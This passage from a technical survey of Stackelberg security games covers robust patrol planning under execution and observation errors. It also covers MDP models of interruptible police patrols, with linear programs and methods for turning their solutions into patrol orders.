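RECON maximizes exactly this measure, so it had to come first, and the size of the gaps is more informative than the ranking. RECON scores 3.4 points higher than maximin, which shows that the attacker's payoffs are still worth knowing when errors reach 0.1.

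The standard plan did badly even with much smaller errors. Its ideal payoff at 80 targets was 2.9, but errors of up to 0.01 could reduce it to −7.0. With payoffs between −10 and 10, losing 0.01 of coverage lowers the defender's payoff at any one target by at most 0.2. Nearly all of the 9.9-point fall must therefore come from the attacker switching to a target where an attack hurts the defender more, as the previous section described.

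### The cost of excess caution

Real errors are rarely the worst possible. Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watches the patrols a fixed number of times, estimates the coverage of each target and strikes the one that looks best. If a target's true coverage is 0.5, his estimate falls within 0.1 of it about two times in three after ten observations, and more than nine times in ten after a hundred.

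In games with 10 targets and 100 observations, RECON with both limits at 0.01 gave the defender an average payoff of 0.56, compared with −0.15 for COBRA. With both limits at 0.1, RECON's average fell to −0.73, a loss of 1.29 points from preparing for errors ten times as large. The simulated officers never missed a patrol, so part of that loss came from guarding against execution errors that didn't occur. A police force with records of missed patrols would do better to estimate α from them than to pick a large number to be safe.

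Planning for an attacker who makes random mistakes is a less drastic precaution. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who chooses each target with probability proportional to e^(λ × his expected payoff). He chooses at random if λ is 0 and picks the best target more reliably as λ grows. With λ = 2 in the two-target game, coverages of 0.49 and 0.51 give the defender an average payoff of only about 0.2, because the attacker still chooses target 2 almost half the time. Coverages of 0.4 and 0.6 give her about 1.5.

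Rahman and colleagues studied decoys in computer networks, where several machines are often equally attractive to an attacker. They tested a plan designed for λ = 2 against 18 simulated attackers, many of whom made a different kind of mistake from the one the plan assumed. It did better than the standard plan against 12 of them, by as much as 1.08 points on payoffs of about −78. It did slightly worse against four, including one that always struck the standard plan's intended target, and about the same against the other two. The plan protects against errors in the attacker's choice of target, but not against a patrol that fails to appear.

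### If the defender knows how likely each error is

A defender with good records may know how likely errors of each size are. She can then maximize her average payoff instead of her worst case. Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, proposed an algorithm called HUNTER that does this in three steps:

1. Draw a sample of possible execution and observation errors from their known distribution.
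2. Treat each sampled combination as a separate attacker type with its own payoffs.
3. Find the plan with the best average result across all the types.

An error in coverage can be treated as a change in payoffs because expected payoffs are linear in coverage. If coverage at target 2 in the two-target game falls 0.05 short of the planned x₂, the defender expects −10 + 10(x₂ − 0.05), which equals −10.5 + 10x₂. She would expect the same if the patrol were carried out perfectly but both her payoffs at that target were half a point lower.

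A good approximation needs many samples, and each sample adds a type. With 5 possible attacks and 200 types, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to match types to attacks. HUNTER calculates an upper bound on the defender's payoff for whole groups of these combinations and explores the most promising group first. It examined about 5,300 groups on average and took 19 minutes. It solved games with 50 types in 18 seconds, while two earlier algorithms couldn't finish them within an hour.

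Yin and Tambe compared HUNTER with RECON on 30 random games with five targets and one resource. Errors were uniformly distributed up to 0.1, and payoffs ranged from −100 to 100. They tried 20 settings of RECON's limits and kept the best, which averaged −5.1. HUNTER averaged 0.6 points more with 20 samples and 0.8 more with 100, and with 100 samples it did better in every game. The advantage is small, and the test measured average payoff, which RECON is not designed to maximize. HUNTER does not guarantee any level of payoff when errors are unfavorable.

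In his thesis summary, *Addressing Uncertainty in Stackelberg Games for Security*, Yin (2012) matches the method to the information available, using HUNTER if the distribution of errors is known and RECON if the defender can only set limits on their size. He left for future work a common mixed case, where a defender such as a police force may have statistics on its own missed patrols but little idea of what attackers can see.

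There is also a middle ground between the average and the worst case. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, lets each player give extra weight to bad outcomes. In his main example, a parameter θ sets the weight, and a player values a random payoff X at

−(1/θ) log E[e^(−θX)],

where E is the average over possible outcomes. An even chance of 4 or −4 averages 0. Under this formula it is worth −0.78 if θ is 0.1 and −3.31 if θ is 1, and its value approaches −4 as θ grows. The defender still needs to know the probabilities, and Sinha proved that even finding an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard. His model deals with uncertain payoffs in general and doesn't represent missed patrols separately.

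### Several kinds of uncertainty at once

Limits are also useful when the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. In *Efficient Approximation for Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld and Kreinovich (2011) set a minimum and a maximum for the attacker's payoff from a successful attack on each target. They argue that security experts can supply such a range more easily than a probability distribution. Their algorithm tries a value for the defender's guaranteed payoff and adds up the coverage that all the targets would need to achieve it. It then raises the value if the defender has enough resources and lowers it if not. The algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact program needed for games with 300.

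*Stop the Compartmentalization* (Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe, 2014) combines limits on the attacker's payoffs with RECON's limits on execution and observation. It also allows for an attacker who doesn't always choose the best target, as long as he never attacks a worse target more often than a better one. This assumption is very cautious. In the two-target game, he could divide his attacks evenly, and the defender could guarantee no more than her maximin payoff of 0.

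The exact program handles all three kinds of uncertainty together but took 85 seconds with only nine targets. If the attacker always chooses what looks best to him, a faster method based on guessing the guarantee can be used. It took 0.05 seconds in games with 320 targets, compared with 144 seconds for i-RECON. It also found slightly better plans than i-RECON when errors in execution and observation were the only uncertainty. For errors up to 0.05, its guarantee was −3.54, compared with −3.84 for i-RECON.

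Combining the limits made a larger difference when the attacker's payoffs were also uncertain. With 80 targets, the fast method guaranteed −2.06 and RECON −2.82, even though Nguyen and colleagues had tuned RECON's limits to compensate. The fast method is therefore better for a defender who can only set limits on the errors and has rough payoff estimates. Like RECON, it requires resources that can each cover any single target, which rules out air marshals on round trips.

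### Several defenders

Planning for the worst case is difficult when several defenders protect different targets. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, argue that no single worst case exists in such games. Suppose that one police force guards a port, another guards an airport, and a small error sends the attacker from the port to the airport. This is the worst case for the airport police but the best for the port police. If each force planned for its own worst case, each would prepare for an attack on its own target, although the attacker can strike only one.

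Ties between targets raise the same problem because the defenders disagree about which one the attacker should choose. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) handles this by having the attacker choose among tied targets by an agreed convention. If one defender changes her plan, the attacker chooses the tied target that is worst for her.

Mutzari and colleagues replaced the worst case with an attacker whose behaviour changes gradually. He strikes each target with some probability, which is less than ε for any target whose payoff to him is more than δ below his best. A small change in his payoffs then causes only a small change in each defender's expected payoff.

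They also showed how to construct an approximate equilibrium, provided the defenders don't have enough resources to make an attack almost certain to fail. Each defender in turn covers the targets where an attack would hurt her most, up to a common level. One target ends up slightly less protected than the rest and attracts nearly all the attacks. No defender can gain more than a small amount by changing her plan, even if the payoffs or the attacker's behaviour differ slightly from those assumed. The result doesn't extend to patrols that fail to take place.

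### After an officer misses a patrol

All these methods fix the coverage probabilities before the day begins, so none of them tells a late officer where to go next.

The margin for missed patrols also becomes too large to be useful on a long route. Suppose each leg has a 10% chance of a delay that ruins the rest of the schedule. The officer completes five legs on time with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so if the plan has her visit a stop at the end of the fifth leg with certainty, that stop needs an α of 0.41. In the two-target game, an execution error of 0.25 already reduces the guarantee to zero.

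An officer who is running late could still do useful work by boarding the next train or inspecting the station where she is. The defender can count on that work only if the plan includes an action for each place and time at which an officer might be.

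## Modelling patrols that can be interrupted

In 2013, Jiang and colleagues developed a security game in which patrol plans include instructions for officers who are running late. Delle Fave and colleagues published a fuller version a year later. The game represents each patrol unit's shift as a Markov decision process (MDP) in which interruptions occur with known probabilities.

### One unit's shift

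The MDP for a patrol unit has five parts:

- States. Each state is a place and a time, such as station B at 9:10.
- Actions, such as riding the next train or patrolling the platform. The choice of actions depends on the state.
- Next states. Every action has an intended next state and may have unintended ones. An officer who boards the 9:10 train intends to reach station C at 9:20, but a sick passenger may keep her on board until 9:40.
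- Transition probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a unit in state s that takes action a ends up in state s′.
- Rewards for other duties. R(s, a, s′) is what the defender gains from that transition apart from stopping attacks, for example because the unit was free to help a lost child.

A move is one complete transition (s, a, s′), even if the unit stays where it is. Time advances with every move, so no unit can be in the same state twice. An artificial start state leads to every state in which a shift may begin, and every shift finishes in an artificial end state.

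Delle Fave and colleagues illustrate the model with two places and three times, numbered 0, 1 and 2 here. At times 0 and 1, the unit can stay where it is, which always succeeds, or try to cross to the other place, which succeeds with probability 0.9. If the crossing fails, the unit stays where it was. The unit starts at place 1 in all the calculations below.

Suppose the defender only wants the unit to be at place 2 at time 2. The fixed schedule "cross, then stay" achieves this 90% of the time. A policy can add the instruction "if you are still at place 1 at time 1, try again", which raises the probability to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%.

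The defender needs records of past interruptions to estimate the transition probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the unit's current state and action, so if an officer who has just made an arrest is more likely to be late again, the state has to include the arrest as well as the place and time. This makes the model larger.

A less obvious assumption is that the attacker does not affect interruptions. Delle Fave and colleagues discuss research on robot patrols in which an attacker strikes twice, the first time to draw a robot away from its route. Their own model leaves out this tactic because the probability of an interruption is the same whatever the attacker does.

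### Adding the attacker

As in the airport model, there may be several types of attacker, and type j occurs with probability pⱼ. The attacker learns the defender's policy, then chooses one attack k and can't change it during the shift. In the two-place example, the only type of attacker picks a place and strikes there at time 1 or time 2. If the unit is there at that time, both sides get 0. Otherwise, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1.

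A route is the full record of a unit's states and actions during a shift. Let t stand for the routes that all the units take on a given day. In the general model, the defender's payoff D and the attacker's payoff A may depend on t in any way at all. The defender's problem is to choose a policy π that maximizes

Σⱼ pⱼ E[D(t, j, kⱼ) + R(t)]

on condition that, for each type j, the attack kⱼ maximizes E[A(t, j, k)].

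Here E is the average over the routes that π may produce, and R(t) is the total reward for other duties along those routes. The condition requires each type of attacker to choose a best response, and the maximization breaks ties in the defender's favour.

An ordinary MDP is much easier to solve than a patrolling game. Its rewards are fixed in advance, so a planner can start at the last time step, find the best action in each state and work backwards. In a patrolling game, guarding place 2 at time 2 is useful only if the attacker might strike there, which depends on the rest of the defender's plan. The defender also usually has to randomize, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

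The best action may even depend on how the unit reached its current state. Suppose a burglar needs several hours at a site and a single patrol visit is enough to stop him. At the same place and time, a unit can spend its remaining time elsewhere if it has already visited the site, but should perhaps go to the site if it has not.

A defender with several units must also decide whether they will coordinate. If unit 1 was due to guard an important target but is dealing with an emergency, the defender could send unit 2 instead. Delle Fave and colleagues call this coupled execution. Under decoupled execution, each unit decides what to do based only on its own route so far, which may protect the targets less well but doesn't require the units to keep in touch.

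### Too many routes

A policy that can depend on the past needs separate instructions for every partial route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the shift, so longer patrols soon become unmanageable. Suppose the unit in the example may start at either place. From each state it can stay, cross successfully or fail to cross, which makes 12 possible moves over the two time steps and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 routes.

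| Time steps | Possible moves | Possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 60 | 118,098 |
| 20 | 120 | about 7 billion |

Adding units multiplies the number of route combinations further, because any route of one unit can occur with any route of another. Over just two time steps, six units have about 34 million combinations of routes but only 72 individual moves in total.

### Probabilities of moves

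The number of moves grows far more slowly than the number of routes, so it would help to describe a policy by how often each unit makes each move. Delle Fave and colleagues use two sets of marginal probabilities for this purpose:

- w(s, a), the probability that the unit reaches state s and takes action a there;
- x(s, a, s′), the probability that it reaches s, takes action a and ends up in s′.

(In the discussion of RECON, x stood for planned coverage. Here it is the probability of a move.)

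To find x for a particular move, one could add up the probabilities of all the routes that contain it. The defender doesn't need to do this, because she can work with w and x directly as long as they satisfy four conditions for each unit:

1. x(s, a, s′) = w(s, a) × T(s, a, s′). The defender controls how often the unit attempts an action, and the transition probabilities determine what happens next.
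2. For every state between the start and the end, the values of x for all moves into the state add up to the same total as the values of w for all actions taken there. Every unit that arrives must do something.
3. The values of w at the artificial start state add up to 1, and so do the values of x for moves into the artificial end state.
4. No w is negative.

These are called flow constraints because they also describe water running through a network of pipes without leaking. A total probability of 1 enters at the start, divides and rejoins along the way, and leaves at the end. An interruption is a branch whose share of the probability the defender can't control.

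Suppose the unit in the example tries to cross at time 0 with probability 5/9 and afterwards stays wherever it is. This gives the following probabilities.

| State | Action | Next state | w | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1, time 0 | Stay | Place 1, time 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Place 1, time 0 | Cross | Place 2, time 1 | 5/9 | 1/2 |
| Place 1, time 0 | Cross (fails) | Place 1, time 1 | 5/9 | 1/18 |
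| Place 1, time 1 | Stay | Place 1, time 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Place 2, time 1 | Stay | Place 2, time 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second and third rows share the same w because they are two results of one action. At time 1, the unit is at place 1 with probability 4/9 + 1/18 = 1/2, which is the probability of the action it takes there.

Every policy, including those that depend on the past or coordinate several units, produces values of w and x that satisfy the constraints. Conversely, any values that satisfy the constraints correspond to a policy the units can carry out, and the defender can derive her patrol orders from that policy.

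### Payoffs that add up move by move

The probabilities of moves are enough to calculate the expected payoffs only if the payoffs are separable. This means that, for a given attacker type and attack, each side's payoff is a sum of contributions from the single moves of single units. If m is a move and Dⱼ(m, k) is what it contributes to the defender's payoff when type j chooses attack k, her expected payoff from the attack is

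Σ x(m) Dⱼ(m, k),

where the sum runs over all the moves of all the units. Each contribution counts as often as the move occurs, and x(m) is the probability that it occurs. The attacker's expected payoff has the same form, with contributions Aⱼ(m, k). Both formulas are linear in x, so the defender no longer needs to know which moves occur together on the same route.

In one correct set of contributions for the two-place example, a move contributes 1 to the attacker's payoff if it arrives at the unattacked place at the time of the attack, and 0 otherwise. The defender's contributions are the same with a minus sign.

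This corrects the published example, which has a different error in each of two papers. Delle Fave and colleagues give the attacker 0 for a move that ends at the attacked place and time and 1 for any other move, then add up both time steps. An attack that the unit stops therefore earns 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 0, and a successful one earns 2 instead of 1. Every total is too high by 1, so the optimal plan stays the same. Jiang and colleagues give the attacker 1 for a move that ends at the attacked place and time and 0 for any other move, so the attacker gains from being caught. With the corrected contributions, the payoffs are separable, as intended in both papers.

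Separability is restrictive when units can duplicate each other's work. Suppose each of two units is at a target half the time, and one unit is enough to protect it. Adding their contributions gives coverage of 1, but true coverage is 1 only if they take turns. It is 0.75 if they act independently and 0.5 if they always go together. The marginal probabilities are the same in all three cases, so they can't determine the payoff. Delle Fave and colleagues mention the same difficulty with robots guarding a perimeter, where a second robot on a stretch adds nothing to the first. In fare inspection, it arises because a passenger pays only one fine however many officers check him.

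If the payoffs are separable, coordinating the units has no value. Policies with the same x give both sides the same expected payoffs, whether or not they coordinate the units or take into account how a unit reached its present state. The defender can therefore let each unit choose its actions based only on its current place and time.

### The linear program for zero-sum games

When the payoffs from attacks are zero-sum, the defender can find an optimal plan with a linear program. It chooses w, x and a number uⱼ for each attacker type so as to maximize

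Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + Σ x(m) R(m)

subject to the flow constraints and, for every type j and every attack k,

uⱼ ≤ Σ x(m) Dⱼ(m, k).

The last condition keeps uⱼ at or below the defender's expected payoff from each attack open to type j. Raising uⱼ as far as possible makes it equal to her expected payoff from the attack that is worst for her, which is the one type j will choose. The program has one variable for each action, each move and each type, so its size no longer depends on the number of routes.

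In the example, the linear program includes four possible attacks, one for each combination of two places and two times. The unit is always at one place or the other, so the two coverages at any time add up to 1. The lower one can't exceed 0.5, so no plan can guarantee the defender more than −0.5. Coverage of place 2 at time 1 is 0.9 times the probability that the unit tries to cross, so for coverage to be 0.5, that probability must be 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. If the unit then stays put, coverage is 0.5 at both places at both times, and the plan is optimal.

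Other plans do equally well. For instance, the unit could try to cross at time 1 with probability 0.3, whichever place it was in. It would then be equally likely to cross in either direction, so coverage would stay at 0.5.

A defender who ignored failed crossings would have the unit try to cross with probability 1/2. If the unit stayed put after a failed crossing, coverage of place 2 would be only 0.45. The attacker would strike there and succeed 55% of the time, giving the defender −0.55 instead of −0.5. The optimal plan avoids this extra loss by having the unit try to cross more often.

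Trying more often can make up for failed crossings only up to a point. If crossings succeeded 60% of the time, the unit would have to try with probability 5/6 to keep coverage at 0.5. If they succeeded 40% of the time, even a unit that always tried would provide coverage of only 0.4 at place 2 at time 1. The defender could bring coverage back to 0.5 by time 2, but the attacker would strike before then.

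RECON could represent the missing 0.05 of coverage at place 2 as an execution error, but it would also have to allow for errors in every other direction. The MDP is more precise because, when a crossing fails, the coverage missing from place 2 is added to place 1, and the unit can still do something useful at the next time step.

### Rewards for other duties

Delle Fave and colleagues proved that the linear program still gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium when the rewards R are included, even though the game as a whole is then no longer zero-sum. For example, helping a lost child benefits the defender without harming the attacker.

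This is because these rewards depend on what the units do but not on which attack the attacker chooses. For any given plan, subtracting the defender's expected reward for other duties from the attacker's payoff lowers his payoff from every attack by the same amount, so his best response doesn't change. The altered game is zero-sum, and in zero-sum games a maximin plan is a strong Stackelberg plan. The published proof does much the same thing by introducing an imaginary attacker type who can't affect anyone's payoff but loses whatever the defender earns from other duties.

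The rewards may still change the defender's plan. Suppose she earns r whenever the unit is at place 1 at time 1, and it is there with probability c, where c is at least 0.5. An attack on place 2 at time 1 then succeeds with probability c, so her total payoff is rc − c. If r is below 1, she does best to keep c at 0.5, as before. If r is above 1, she should keep the unit at place 1 until time 1 and accept that an attack on place 2 will succeed. Whoever sets the rewards therefore also decides how much protection the police should give up for their other work.

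### The mixed-integer program for other games

If the payoffs from attacks are not zero-sum but there is only one attacker type, the defender can still use the method that solved the two-target game, with one linear program for each possible attack. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) describes this method for games in general. For patrols, the flow constraints replace the requirement that the probabilities of the leader's actions add up to 1.

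With several attacker types, the defender would need a separate program for every combination of responses. Ten types with four possible attacks each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million. A mixed-integer program covers them all at once, using a variable yⱼ(k) that is 1 if type j chooses attack k and 0 otherwise.

The defender's expected payoff now contains products of x and y, which a linear program can't handle. Letchford gives a compact way around this for ordinary games that also works for patrols. It adds a variable zⱼ(m, k), which equals x(m) if type j chooses attack k and is 0 otherwise. The constraints are

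- the flow constraints on w and x;
- Σₖ yⱼ(k) = 1 for each type, so that he chooses one attack;
- 0 ≤ zⱼ(m, k) ≤ yⱼ(k), which makes z zero for every attack he doesn't choose;
- Σₖ zⱼ(m, k) = x(m), which makes z equal to x(m) for the attack he does choose;
- Σₘ zⱼ(m, k) [Aⱼ(m, k) − Aⱼ(m, k′)] ≥ 0 for every pair of attacks k and k′, so that no other attack would pay him more.

The program maximizes

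Σ pⱼ zⱼ(m, k) Dⱼ(m, k) + Σ x(m) R(m),

where the first sum runs over all types, moves and attacks and the second over all moves.

The compact problem can be solved in polynomial time for zero-sum games and games with one attacker type, but not in general, contrary to what Delle Fave and colleagues say. A patrol with a single time step and no interruptions can represent any ordinary game with several attacker types, and finding the best commitment in such games is NP-hard. Counting moves removes the difficulty caused by the number of routes, but not the difficulty caused by the number of attacker types.

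The fragile ties described earlier also return in games that are not zero-sum. Suppose the defender loses 3 instead of 1 when an attack on place 2 succeeds, and the rest of the example is unchanged. In her optimal plan, the unit still tries to cross with probability 5/9. The attacker is indifferent, so he attacks place 1 under the tie-breaking rule, and her expected payoff is −0.5.

If crossings succeed 85% of the time instead of 90%, coverage of place 2 falls to 0.47. The attacker strikes there, and the defender's payoff falls to −1.58. If the unit had tried to cross with probability 0.6, coverage of place 2 would have been 0.51, enough to keep the attacker at place 1. This would have lowered the defender's payoff by only 0.04 if the original estimate had been right. An MDP accounts for interruptions at the estimated rate, but the defender still needs a margin in case the estimate is wrong.

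### Coordinated units

When a unit's usefulness depends on where the others are, the defender can treat all the units as a single unit. Delle Fave and colleagues combine the units' separate MDPs into a product MDP, where a state is the location of every unit at a given time and an action is a set of instructions, one for each unit. If interruptions affect the units independently, the probability of a joint transition is the product of the units' individual transition probabilities.

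The units' actions may take different lengths of time. One unit may be on a train for two time steps while another patrols a platform for one. The product MDP handles this with extra states for a unit in the middle of an action, and the unit can't choose another action until the current one ends.

When units coordinate, payoffs only need to add up over their joint moves, a weaker condition called partial separability. This covers a target that needs at least one unit, because the joint state shows whether any unit is there. The same kind of program finds the best coordinated policy, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of units. Two units on a line with 20 stations have 400 combinations of positions at each time, and six units have 64 million. Delle Fave and colleagues left open how to compute good policies for large, uncoordinated teams when payoffs aren't separable.

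### Why other sequential games are harder

The patrolling game is a special case of both extensive-form games and stochastic games. In an extensive-form game, players move in turn along the branches of a tree, and chance may decide some of the branches. In a stochastic game, both players act repeatedly, and their actions determine the next state, possibly with some randomness. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in general for both.

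Letchford's proof for games with chance moves shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. In the corresponding game, the follower first decides whether to accept a fixed loss or continue. If he continues, chance picks one of the items. He can then either give the leader a payoff proportional to the item's value and take a loss proportional to its weight, or refuse and let her move.

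The follower will agree only if the leader has committed to making refusal just as bad for him. Each such threat gains her the value of an item but also makes continuing less attractive to him. If the total weight of the items she has chosen exceeds the limit, he takes the fixed loss at the start and she gets nothing. Her best commitment therefore solves the knapsack problem.

The leader's problem is hard because the follower makes a decision at every item, and she must choose which decisions to influence. With 50 items, he has more than 10¹⁵ combinations of responses. In the patrolling game, the attacker chooses once, before the shift begins, and sees nothing he could react to, so each type has only as many responses as there are attacks. Together with separable payoffs, these limits on the attacker let the defender solve the one-type game with a few moderately sized linear programs.

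According to *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015), a leader can also get as close as she likes to the best commitment in reasonable time in a sequential game if the game is a tree with chance moves and only one player acts at each point. This result is of little use for patrols. The computation time depends on the size of the tree, which needs a separate branch for every route, or billions of branches for a shift of 20 time steps. The method also assumes that players see each other's earlier moves, but the defender doesn't know which attack the attacker has chosen.

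Letchford proved that computing the leader's optimal commitment in a stochastic game is NP-hard, at least when she can't send the follower signals. This holds whether she considers only the present state or remembers the entire history. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) adapts an existing algorithm, QPACE, to find approximate solutions when she can send signals.

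Later research on the general problem shows how much the patrolling model benefits from assuming that the attacker acts only once. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) studies followers who act at every step and may respond to the full history of the game. Against such followers, a policy based only on the current state may not be good enough for the leader, and working backwards from the last step can fail. In one example, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot, or let the game continue. Working backwards can leave the leader with 1 and the follower with 0, when they could have had 2 and 4.

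Their solution is also an MDP, but its states are much more complicated than the location and time that a patrol unit needs to know in a game with separable payoffs. Each state is a set of probability distributions over the possible histories of the game, one for each way the follower might have behaved.

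## What each side does in equilibrium, and how patrol orders are drawn from it

The solution to the linear program is a list of probabilities, w for each action and x for each move. Officers can't follow probabilities directly, so the defender has to convert them into instructions for each place and time.

In equilibrium, the defender usually randomizes, but each type of attacker can do as well by choosing one attack as by randomizing. The expected payoff from mixing attacks is a weighted average of their expected payoffs, so it can't exceed the best of them. In the two-place example, the attacker expects 0.5 from each of the four possible attacks, so all are best responses.

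The defender commits to a policy first, so the attacker has no reason to hide his choice of target by randomizing. If they moved at the same time, he might have to randomize, because she would send her patrols to any target he was certain to strike.

### From probabilities to a policy

To find how often a unit in state s should take action a, the defender divides the probability of that action by the total for all actions in the same state:

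π(s, a) = w(s, a) / Σ w(s, a′)

In the two-place example, the unit reaches place 1 at time 1 with probability 1/2, and w for staying there is also 1/2. Dividing w by that probability gives 1, so a unit in that state always stays. If the total for a state is zero, the unit never reaches it under the model, and any instruction will do. It's still sensible to supply one, in case an interruption that the model leaves out puts the unit there.

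Delle Fave and colleagues proved that this policy reproduces the original probabilities. The proof works forward in time. If the unit reaches a state with the right probability, the division ensures that it takes each action there with the right probability, and the transition probabilities then ensure that it reaches the next states with the right probabilities too.

The policy ignores how the unit reached its current state. Suppose that the unit in the example starts by trying to cross with probability 5/9, and then follows these instructions at time 1:

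- if the crossing failed, try again;
- if the unit stayed at place 1 by choice, stay there;
- if it reached place 2, try to return with probability 1/9.

A unit at place 1 has to remember why it is there, because the policy has two instructions for that place. The probability of being at place 1 after a failed crossing is 1/18, and the total probability of being there is 1/2. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/9, so the defender can replace the two instructions with one, "try to cross with probability 1/9". Coverage is 0.5 at both places and both times under either policy.

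The routes differ, however. With the simpler policy, the unit sometimes stays at time 0 and crosses at time 1, which it never did before. This doesn't affect the payoffs because an attack happens at a single time, and only the unit's position at that time matters. When payoffs are separable, the same argument applies to any policy that depends on the past.

### Issuing the orders

Delle Fave and colleagues suggest making all the random draws before the shift, so that officers don't need a random-number generator or constant contact with headquarters on patrol. Headquarters draws one action for every state the unit might reach, using the probabilities in the policy. This gives the unit a definite plan that also covers interruptions. Because time always moves forward, the unit uses each draw at most once, so its moves have the same probabilities as if it had drawn each action when it was needed.

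The officer doesn't need the whole plan, most of which covers situations that won't arise that day. Headquarters can keep it and issue orders as follows:

1. Send the route the unit will take if every action succeeds.
2. If an interruption takes the unit off this route, the officer reports her place and time.
3. Look up the planned actions from that state onwards and send them as a new route.

Suppose the orders drawn for the two-place example are to cross from place 1 at time 0 and to stay put at time 1, whichever place the officer is in. Her first route takes her to place 2, where she stays. If the crossing fails, she reports that she is at place 1 at time 1, and her new order is to stay there. In Los Angeles, officers requested these updates through a phone application.

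### A small number of definite plans

Drawing a separate action for each state can produce a huge number of plans. With two places, 20 time steps and two options in every state, there are 2⁴⁰, or more than a trillion. This is a problem if officers have to train for each plan they may receive. Delle Fave and colleagues therefore give a procedure for achieving the same probabilities with far fewer plans:

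1. Choose a definite plan that uses only actions with positive probability.
2. Calculate how often a unit following this plan would take each action.
3. Give the plan the largest weight that doesn't use up more than the available probability of any action.
4. Subtract the plan's share and repeat with the remaining probabilities until none are left.

Each round uses up the probability of at least one action. With 20 time steps, there are 80 state-action pairs, so at most 80 plans are needed.

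The two-place example needs only two. The table shows the first round, which starts with the plan "cross, then stay wherever you are".

| Action | Probability to assign | Probability under this plan | Left after giving it weight 5/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1, time 0: stay | 4/9 | 0 | 4/9 |
| Place 1, time 0: cross | 5/9 | 1 | 0 |
| Place 1, time 1: stay | 1/2 | 1/10 | 4/9 |
| Place 2, time 1: stay | 1/2 | 9/10 | 0 |

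The weight can be at most 5/9, which is the whole probability of crossing. The remaining 4/9 is the plan "stay at place 1 throughout". The defender can therefore choose between these two plans at the start of each shift, with probabilities 5/9 and 4/9.

### When units have to coordinate

If payoffs are separable, each unit can draw its orders independently. If payoffs aren't separable, for instance because a second officer at a target adds nothing, the defender can use the product MDP, which treats the whole team as one unit. The same division gives her a policy, but each action is now a set of instructions for all the units. If one unit is delayed, the others may need new orders too, so they all have to stay in touch.

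The size of the product MDP limits this method to small teams. Officers underground may also have no signal, or may keep their radios off to avoid revealing where they are. *Unleashing Dec-MDPs in Security Games* (Shieh, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) addresses these problems with a decentralized MDP, or Dec-MDP. Each unit follows its own policy and knows only its own place and time, but the defender chooses the policies jointly and draws one set for the whole team before the shift. The units can therefore avoid duplicating patrols even when they can't communicate, which they couldn't do if each unit's policy were drawn separately. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues) examines how much defenders lose when they fail to synchronize their random choices, and gives the port of Boston as a real case.

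In Shieh and colleagues' model, k units at the same place and time stop an attack with probability

1 − (1 − ξ)ᵏ,

where ξ is the probability that one unit would stop it. If ξ is 0.6, a second unit raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.84. If ξ is 1, the second unit adds nothing.

There are too many sets of policies to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds others only if they help. For each possible attack, it finds the best mix of the sets it has so far and calculates how much extra coverage would be worth at each place and time. It then looks for a new set that provides coverage where it is worth most, and stops when it finds no improvement.

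Finding the best new set is NP-hard, so the algorithm plans for one unit at a time. Shieh, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *An extended study on addressing defender teamwork while accounting for uncertainty*, explain that it avoids counting the same coverage twice by rewarding each unit only for what it adds to the coverage already planned. With ξ at 0.6, a unit adds 0.6 at an empty station but only 0.24 at a station where another unit is certain to be. If the other unit has a 10% chance of being delayed elsewhere, the expected addition is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.24, or about 0.28. Planning for each unit is then an ordinary MDP, solvable by working backwards.

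The resulting plan may not be optimal, but Shieh and colleagues computed plans for 35 targets, while existing Dec-MDP solvers ran out of memory with more than four. Their model also covers emergencies that the whole team hears about. If there is a bomb threat, for example, a designated unit leaves its patrol for the rest of the shift, and the others switch to instructions that allow for its absence.

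They also tested what happens if the defender underestimates delays. When units had a 10% chance of delay instead of the assumed 5%, policies with one fixed action per state lost more than 30% of their value. Policies that randomized among actions of similar value lost less than 10%, although they did slightly worse than the fixed policies when the estimate was correct.

### If the attacker sees part of the day's patrol

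All these methods assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but can't see the day's patrol and react to it. In the two-place example, both plans in the mix have the unit stay put after time 1, so an attacker who sees where it is at time 1 can strike the other place at time 2 and be certain of success.

The defender can prevent this by having the unit try to cross with probability 5/9 at both time 0 and time 1, whichever place it is in. From either place, it is equally likely to be at place 1 or place 2 at the next time step. Seeing the unit at time 1 doesn't help the attacker, who still succeeds only half the time. This policy and the mix of two plans are equally good in the linear program because they give the same coverage.

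Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, describe a similar problem in a wildlife reserve. Two rangers protect four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, using a mix of three fixed plans. A poacher who checks a single area in the morning can always identify an area that will be unguarded in the afternoon. Decomposing a policy into as few plans as possible makes training easier but may reveal more to an observer.

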